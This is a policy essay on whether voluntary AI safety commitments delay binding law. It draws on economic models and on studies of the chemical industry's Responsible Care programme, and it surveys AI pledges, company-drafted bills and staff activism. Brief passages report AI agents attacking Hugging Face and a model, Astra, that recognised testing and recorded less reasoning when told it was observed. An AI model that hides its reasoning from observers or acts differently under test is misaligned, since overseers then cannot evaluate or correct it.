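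At a debate on 1 December, Butler suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give companies consistent rules without lowering the standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks but opposed a proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

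## Research on whether voluntary rules delay laws

The timing of AI pledges and bills is weak evidence of whether voluntary commitments delay legislation, but economists and political scientists have studied the question in other industries, mostly polluting ones. They have modelled why a company would restrain itself before a law requires it, and tested whether voluntary measures reduce people's support for a law. They have also checked whether companies that join a voluntary programme behave better than those that don't.

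### How a voluntary offer can stop a campaign

An established company can sometimes keep a competitor out of its market by investing so heavily that the newcomer would lose money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, apply this idea to politics. In their model, consumers who want stricter rules must bear a cost to enter politics, and a company can deter them by voluntarily restraining itself, which gives them part of what they want.

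As a simplified example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, suppose a law would be worth 100 to a group of advocates. A campaign for it costs them 20 and succeeds with probability 0.4. If the company offers nothing, campaigning brings them 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 on average, so they campaign.

Now suppose the company adopts a voluntary measure worth V to the advocates, and keeps it whether or not they campaign. Winning would gain them only the difference between the law and the measure, so they campaign only if

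0.4 × (100 − V) > 20

When V = 50, the offer raises the advocates' average result from campaigning from 20 to 50, because they would still have the measure if they lost. But it also raises their result from not campaigning from 0 to 50, so they no longer gain anything by campaigning.

The size of the offer depends on how serious the threat is. The last two columns of the table below give the value of a campaign if the company offers nothing.

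| Chance of success | Smallest offer that stops the campaign | Average value to advocates, after paying for the campaign | Average value to people who pay nothing towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 60 | 80 |

At a probability of 0.2, the company doesn't need to offer anything, because the campaign would only just cover its cost. The company has to offer more if the campaign is cheaper, just as it does if the campaign is more likely to succeed. If the campaign cost 10 instead of 20, the company would have to offer 75 to stop it at a probability of 0.4.

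The company also has to find the offer worthwhile. Suppose the law would cost it 100, so that facing the campaign costs it 40 on average. If measures worth 50 to the advocates also cost the company 50, it does better to face the campaign. If it can satisfy the advocates with measures that cost it only 25, it saves 15. This gives companies a reason to look for promises that please advocates and cost little, including promises to do what they already do.

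### When forestalling leaves people worse off

Forestalling a law does not necessarily hurt the advocates. In the example, they get 50 for certain instead of a campaign worth 20 on average. They are no worse off in any row of the table, because they drop a campaign only for an offer that is at least as good for them.

People who would benefit from the law without paying for the campaign can still lose when advocates accept a voluntary offer. If the campaign has a 0.8 probability of success, an offer of 75 satisfies the advocates because it saves them the money and effort of campaigning. The rest of the public doesn't share those savings and gets 75 instead of the 80 that the campaign would have brought them on average.

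The result also depends on whether the company keeps its promise. If it promises 50 and delivers 10, the advocates have given up a campaign worth 20 for 10. They break even if the company delivers 40% of what it promised. (The sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored on the 2023 White House commitments averaged 53%, but that is a share of yes-or-no questions, not of the commitments' value.) Advocates who expected to receive only 10 would have campaigned anyway, since 0.4 × 90 is 36. So the company gains from breaking its promise only if the advocates find out late, when public attention may have moved on. If the chance of success has fallen to 0.2 by then, the company can drop the measure and the advocates still have no campaign worth starting.

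A company can also offer less by threatening to withdraw the measure if anyone campaigns. The advocates would then compare V with the 20 they expect from campaigning, so an offer of 20 would be enough to stop them.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory with data on toxic chemical releases in US states. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to reduce their releases. This supports the idea that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it is weaker evidence that they prevented any laws. Members of conservation groups may also influence companies in other ways, for example as customers or neighbours.

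### Voluntary programmes and support for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested experimentally how people respond when companies restrain themselves. The participants were voters, activists (reached with help from the conservation group Audubon) and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

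These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the timing of a pledge and a failed bill, because the researchers controlled what participants learned about the companies. But they measured survey responses, and an official deciding on a real bill also hears from lobbyists, campaigners and constituents. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that companies can use private rules to influence government only within limits.

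In the example above, the company's offer changed what the advocates stood to gain but not their chance of winning. If a pledge also reassures officials, as in the finding above, that chance falls. A pledge that is worth nothing to the advocates but lowers their chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2 would be enough to stop the campaign. The advocates would lose the 20 they could have expected to gain, even though the company had not broken any promise.

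A pledge could also have the opposite effect. Suppose the company offers 50, and its experience with the measure convinces legislators that a law would be practical. If this raises the chance of success to 0.6, the advocates' expected gain from campaigning is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is more than the cost. People who expect a pledge to lead to codification are assuming that it will make a law easier to pass. The experiments suggest that this assumption is risky, at least for environmental rules, though they tested support for much stricter regulation, not for writing the companies' own measures into law.

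Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a longer contest in which activists can also boycott a company. Without a regulator, the option to self-regulate helps activists and hurts the company, because a boycott can force the company to act. With a regulator, the option helps the company and hurts activists. The company restrains itself to prevent public regulation, while activists boycott it to make regulation more likely.

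This is less reassuring than the one-off example, in which the advocates always did at least as well by accepting the offer. A likely reason is that activists have to keep spending resources on a boycott while everyone waits. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* also concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, a company benefits from letting socially responsible employees correct social harms, perhaps because they will accept lower pay for work they believe in. In some settings, the company does best by lobbying for bad rules and then profiting by doing more than they require. Its good conduct can therefore raise or lower social welfare, depending on how much it costs to capture the political process. In either case, the employees could be sincere and do valuable work.

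### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

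Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

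King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. About a third belonged to participating companies. They used the reports on toxic emissions that US plants above a certain size must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

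Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that the programme made its members perform worse is therefore weak, but neither analysis showed that it helped.

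Companies outside the programme accounted for most of the change in the pace of improvement. After 1990 their yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for participants. The programme could still easily have looked like a success, because the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside pressure towards companies that had not joined. A careless company could also use membership as a "smoke screen", because it made the company look careful.

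There are more innocent explanations. Participants may have reported their emissions more accurately in 1990, which would make them look more polluting at the start. They may also have already made the easiest improvements.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later tried to address the main difficulty, that companies chose whether to join. A company whose pollution was unusually hard to reduce might join to get help, and its slow progress would then make the programme look less effective than it was. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana fell after Dow joined for that reason, more of the reduction could be attributed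 to the programme.

The study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that participation did not, on average, reduce pollution relative to output, using the number of employees as a rough proxy for output. In several versions of the analysis, participation raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9% relative to comparable plants. Since this pollution was falling by about 6% a year across all plants, joining would have offset roughly a year's progress.

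Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised some of the data in the earlier study, in which a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Even so, two studies with different methods found no benefit, so the result is harder to blame on one study's weaknesses.

The industry responded that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to a statement in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Neither study covers the years after these changes, so their results apply to the earlier programme, which had no outside checks or penalties.

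The studies also did not test whether Responsible Care delayed a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the trade association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Such documents can show what the industry wanted, but not whether legislators would have acted without the programme.

### Why legal oversight matters

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves. They studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less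 likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

This need not contradict the model by Maxwell and colleagues. In that model, companies restrain themselves because they fear a law, and a general prospect of legislation is different from an explicit threat to punish a particular facility. A company may also make a promise because of a threat and then have less reason to keep it when the threat passes. Close observation would help because it continues after the promise.

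The finding about poor records also helps explain the results for Responsible Care. The programme attracted relatively heavy polluters, and such companies may be less likely to keep their promises. The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did, so those companies could keep benefiting from the programme's reputation.

The American nuclear industry had a more successful programme, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees, who studied both industries, thought it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited the competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a company that ignored the institute. The institute twice passed its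 own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

From this comparison, King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". An association of the companies themselves might use penalties for its members' own purposes, and antitrust rules limit what it can do to them. An outsider who knows too little cannot tell which companies deserve a penalty. This hypothesis is based largely on two industries, but the Clean Air Act results fit it reasonably well.

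### Applying the research to AI

Frontier developers share a reputation, as chemical companies did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, politicians sought stricter rules for the whole industry. A careful developer therefore has reason to want its rivals to sign a pledge, and a careless one can benefit from signing. The research on pollution suggests that signing a pledge is not evidence of better conduct.

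It is much harder to tell whether an AI pledge has worked than to evaluate Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because the law required companies to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. AI has no comparable public record, and California publishes only anonymised summaries of the incidents that developers report. Emissions also occur every year, while the worst AI dangers may lead to a single disaster or none at all. King and Lenox similarly decided not to judge chemical companies by their accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance.

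Researchers also have few companies to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company in a concentrated industry joins a programme at the same time, its effects are difficult to identify. Malhotra and colleagues found that programmes with such broad participation also reduce support for a law the most. An AI pledge signed by every leading developer would therefore be especially effective at forestalling legislation, and researchers would have particular difficulty evaluating it.

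The nuclear example is only partly encouraging for AI. There are few frontier developers, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another, but they compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators did. The United States has no agency with powers over AI comparable to those of its nuclear regulator. Few outsiders are both independent and well informed, because assessors depend on developers for access and most advocates have no access.

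Delay may also do more harm in AI. A law on chemical emissions that passes two years late will mostly apply to the same plants. Within two years, AI companies may be using far more capable models, and legislators may have to rethink a bill's thresholds and tests. The simple example leaves this out because the law's value is fixed at 100 no matter when it passes.

Differences in how much AI advocates value a law help explain why they respond so differently to the same offer. Suppose a campaign for the law costs 20 and has a 0.4 chance of success. Someone who values the law at 100 will stop campaigning if a voluntary measure provides half its benefits. Someone who thinks the law might prevent a catastrophe could value it at 1,000, and will stop only if the measure provides at least 95% of the benefits. A moderate pledge can therefore divide a coalition even if its members agree about what the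 pledge contains and how likely the companies are to keep it.

No published study seems to have measured whether AI pledges reduce support for AI laws, but researchers could adapt the earlier experiments. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of state legislators that the leading developers had already promised to hire auditors, then ask the whole group about a bill requiring annual audits. They could also tell some of that half which promises the companies had kept, to see whether a poor record restored support for the bill.

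## Whether to engage with company-drafted terms

When a company offers advocates or safety researchers a draft commitment, they can suggest better wording, sign it, offer to check compliance or attack it in public. Research on other industries suggests that their choice matters, because even a modest voluntary measure can weaken support for a law. The table compares how the eight AI cases turned out.

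| Case | Who drafted | Insiders who took part | Who was absent | Who checks | What a breach costs | Binding rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Officials and companies | Executives | Civil society, as far as the record shows | Nobody officially; researchers scored public documents | Bad publicity | An executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025 |
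| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023–2026 | Anthropic, using an idea from METR and Paul Christiano | Staff and evaluators | Governments and the public | Mostly Anthropic; a third party reviews its procedures yearly | Bad publicity; Anthropic can also change the text | Laws that require frameworks, but no duty to pause |
| Employees' letters, 2024 and 2026 | Employees, with some help from OpenAI in 2026 | Serving and former staff | Officials had no known role | Nobody | Nothing | Some whistleblower protection in SB 53; nothing yet on pacing |
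| California's bills, 2024–2026 | Legislators, who accepted some company amendments | Companies, serving and former staff | None of the main groups | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | SB 53 itself, then rules for auditors |
| European code, 2025 | Thirteen independent experts | Model providers | Critics, from the providers' separate meetings | The AI Office and outside evaluators | Fines under the AI Act | The AI Act, which came before the code |
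| White House Accord, 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, with other executives | Chief executives | Safety advocates and assessors, in published accounts | An auditor each company chooses | Bad publicity, possibly an FTC case | None so far |
| Embedded assessors, 2026 | Companies and assessors | Assessors | Regulators and the public | The assessors, within limits the company sets | Mostly bad publicity | None so far; California is considering one |
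| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | Anthropic | Its policy staff | The public, until the text leaked | Evaluators each company chooses, and the Commerce Department | A court could halt a model in an emergency | None so far |

### Patterns and exceptions

When companies write the terms of a pledge, those that break it usually face only bad publicity. Companies can face fines in California and Europe, where laws back the terms. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because only a state can fine anyone. But a company could sign a contract that lets an outsider delay a release, and no frontier developer seems to have done so.

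Legislators have mostly codified what companies were already doing. California, New York and the EU all require safety frameworks, which the leading developers had already published, but none turned Anthropic's promise to pause into a legal duty.

Outsiders had the least influence when the drafting was quick and private, as with the accord and Anthropic's bill. The European drafting took more than nine months, and rights groups got the text's coverage of discrimination partly restored. However, a law also backed the European experts' work, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

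Company-drafted terms are sometimes stricter than the law. Anthropic's first scaling policy was stricter on pausing than SB 53, and Anthropic's terms for METR go beyond anything the law requires. The policy's weakness was that Anthropic could change it. The thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter, by contrast, had no authority over any company, but California now requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel similar to the one they asked for.

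The eight cases also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the same few companies appear in nearly all of them and each text influenced later ones.

### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how AI companies try to influence American policy. They count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if industry influence caused it and it harms the public interest. Under this definition, a critic who calls the late removal of compulsory audits from SB 53 regulatory capture would have to show both that companies caused legislators to remove the audits and that the audits would have served the public.

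The first author conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people from American civil society and four Europeans. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

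| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby and meet officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers, who may then influence policy |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what officials learn about AI systems |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing |
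| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and what they publish |

Agenda-setting is the channel of influence most relevant to voluntary commitments. Wei and colleagues cite the 2023 White House commitments and Anthropic's scaling policy as examples. A think-tank executive told them that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. The researchers add that this is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

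The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating military strategy with generals who produce all the statistics. An advocate who comments on a company's risk thresholds faces the same difficulty, because they can improve the wording of a threshold, but the company may be the only one with the data to show whether it is too high.

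Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules designed to keep out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is blunter and refers to "Government Complicity" in its subtitle.

The counts measure how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much it changed any policy. The list may have prompted some answers. Company staff had no chance to reply, and the interviews took place before most of the events in the table above.

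### The case for engaging

Working with a company gives outsiders information they could not get otherwise. Holden Karnofsky made a broader argument in July 2025, six months after joining Anthropic. He said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a frontier company can reduce risk by gathering data on what advanced AI can do, developing cheap safety measures that rivals might copy, and trying out policies that regulators could later require. METR's work inside Anthropic supports the point about data, since outsiders without that access could not have measured how fast the company's AI research was accelerating.

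But information does not give an assessor power over a release. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. The testers had found that the model could recognize about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading.

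Engagement can also improve the wording. Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that people who wanted a pause could get companies to write down the conditions for one. Anthropic wrote down such conditions but later deleted them. The European code is a better example, because critics got its wording on discrimination restored and no company can delete it. Improving the wording can also mean asking for less, which thezvi thought helped the employees' statement of July 2026 attract signatures.

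Once a promise is public, critics can measure the company against it. Altman's pledge let thezvi and others show that OpenAI's contracts with assessors fell short of it. Without the pledge, they could only have said that they wanted more. This works less well when a promise contains its own exception, because the company can then lower its standards without breaking the promise. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's framework has since 2025 included a clause under which the company might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

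Legislators can also adopt company-drafted terms, as Karnofsky hoped. SB 53 did this by giving companies' own frameworks legal force. But the commentary site AI Central objected that if Congress codified the White House Accord, the signatories would have written the rules and complied with them before anyone else had to. Smaller developers would then bear the full cost of setting up the same teams and committees.

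Experts disagree about how much this motivates companies. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices in law so that competitors have to match them. An economist replied that such barriers are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons too, argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Whatever the motive, legislators can protect smaller companies by exempting them from a law's main duties, as California did in SB 53.

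Anthropic's draft bill is a stronger reason for caution, because it would have overridden state laws already in force. Advocates who help a company write a model law should therefore check which laws it would override.

### The case against engaging

Respected people can make weak terms look adequate. One think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that voluntary announcements are meant to persuade policymakers that companies are developing AI thoughtfully. Amodei's signature on the accord, for example, let Trump present the best-known advocate of slowing down as part of an industry consensus. METR showed how to limit this problem when it warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight.

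This objection applies more to signing a text than to commenting on one. Suppose a company asks an advocacy group to review a promise to hire "an independent auditor". The group could suggest a definition of independence and a deadline, publish its reply, and refuse to let the company list it as a supporter. The promise becomes easier to check if the company accepts the changes, and the public can see what the company rejected if it doesn't. If the company insists on confidential comments, the public can't see what it rejected, and the group has much less reason to take part.

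People who rely on a company for access may also become reluctant to criticise it. In a policy brief for the AI institute Mila, von Knebel warns of a similar danger for regulators, who lose public accountability if private companies alone decide what counts as expert knowledge. METR and Redwood acknowledged that concern about future access affected how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. But METR's later work at Anthropic led a METR staff member to say publicly that Anthropic's models appeared to have crossed a threshold in the company's own policy. Assessors who depend on access can evidently still report damaging findings, though the public can't see which criticisms they decided not to make.

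Company terms can also divide advocates. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier development. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She had called Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who joined Anthropic, a sellout, and described thezvi's work as "the definition of regulatory capture". Shapira, who also belongs to PauseAI US, objected to her speculation about people's psychology.

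Some of this division comes from differences over how much a law is worth, as the research on forestalling would predict. But the division does not always prevent cooperation. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, thezvi and Nathan Calvin were among the bill's harshest critics, though both had welcomed some of the industry's other steps.

The most serious objection to engaging is that it may reduce pressure for a law. The best evidence for this comes from the experiments on environmental programmes. In AI, OpenAI asked California in 2025 to accept a voluntary federal agreement as compliance with state rules, which shows how a company can use a pledge in this way. The 2023 White House commitments are a counterexample, because a binding order followed within about three months. But that administration already wanted binding rules, and a pledge is more dangerous when officials are looking for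 a reason not to act.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list their shares within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Staff who own shares may lose money if strict terms slow their employer down. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company withhold equity from anyone who refused to stay quiet, which is the clearest evidence that equity can silence people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, later wrote that researchers were "some of the only people in a position to warn the public", as quoted in Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Equity does not silence everyone. More than 500 Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though the statement contained no requests to their employer.

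Confidentiality is harder to study because the evidence is itself confidential. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post by a critic of Anthropic, disputes a co-founder's claim that the company's non-disparagement clauses were ambiguous, citing former employees who say they were explicit. In November, 80,000 Hours (2026) accused Google of adding clauses that gag its staff.

Dismissals may have a similar effect. The Indian Express reported that Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote: "Raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next." OpenAI disputes this and says many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations, according to Financial Express. But staff who are unsure what contact is allowed may still avoid outside assessors.

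Assessors such as METR and AVERI refuse cash from the companies they examine. This removes an obvious incentive to favor those companies, but the assessors still depend on them for access. AI Central reports that the FTC plans to compel testimony from METR, as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. The testimony could help the public learn what assessors saw, but it could also make companies share less with assessors.

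Academic advice is not necessarily independent either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 paper by Bommasani and colleagues that called for policy based on science and evidence. The 2024 paper did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers might have agreed with the paper anyway, but they needed to know about these ties to judge it.

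Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues disagreed about the effect of people moving between companies and government. One, who compared AI with the young nuclear industry of the 1950s, expected a lot of this movement because few credible leaders on AI policy today are independent of the industry. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of technology companies. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

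Paul Christiano's career is harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours notes that he worked at OpenAI and in government and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also presented his November 2026 lecture as a warning about AI risk, so his ties have not kept him quiet. A rule against moving between AI companies and government would have deprived the government of an unusually knowledgeable official. Requiring disclosure and barring officials from handling a former employer's case would sacrifice less expertise.

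People with conflicts of interest can still be right. A reader can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as an employee's criticism of a current employer, and look for independent support when a claim benefits the person making it.

### Organised pressure from inside and outside

In a podcast episode published on 3 November 2026, Wiblin argued that insiders and outside critics should combine efforts to hold AI companies to account. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes resign in public, journalists to uncover what companies are doing, experts to explain what is wrong with it, and advocates to make sure people notice. He thinks this work has achieved a lot for the modest effort put into it, partly because many company employees want to do the right thing. He also thinks events are moving too fast to wait for governments every time.

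OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements is the best evidence for his argument. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign might have gone unnoticed without Vox's reporting, and Vox needed documents from people with inside knowledge. Similarly, Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill only after a leak let outside experts criticise it.

Staff pressure also seems to reach executives. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, employees of several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise, a dozen of them told The Irish Times. Six people said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Some workers formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to seek stronger protections. That week Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Three weeks later, *How employees forced OpenAI's president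 to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported another case of staff getting their way, based on internal Slack messages.

But some campaigns have failed. More than a hundred current and former employees asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, and he vetoed it. OpenAI did not reinstate the three researchers, and its contracts with assessors fell well short of Altman's promise despite months of public attention. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of such campaigns, so their success rate is unknown.

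The successes also required little of the companies. A developer can drop a gag clause or revise a draft bill without falling behind its rivals, but it may fall behind if it delays a model. Rodriguez points out that each week of delay gives competitors a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. Altman's offer to his staff also depended on rivals slowing down, and companies feared that agreeing to slow down together could break antitrust law, two people told The Irish Times. Organised pressure can therefore improve how a single company behaves, but it is much less likely to make that company slow down alone. To get a slowdown, advocates would probably need a law or an enforceable agreement that also covers the company's competitors.

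Wiblin's strategy relies on companies' fear that their staff will lose faith in them, and Elmore is trying to make staff lose that faith. Her attacks may therefore give employees who stay more influence over management. But if she persuaded all the most worried employees to leave, nobody would be left inside to object to the next draft.
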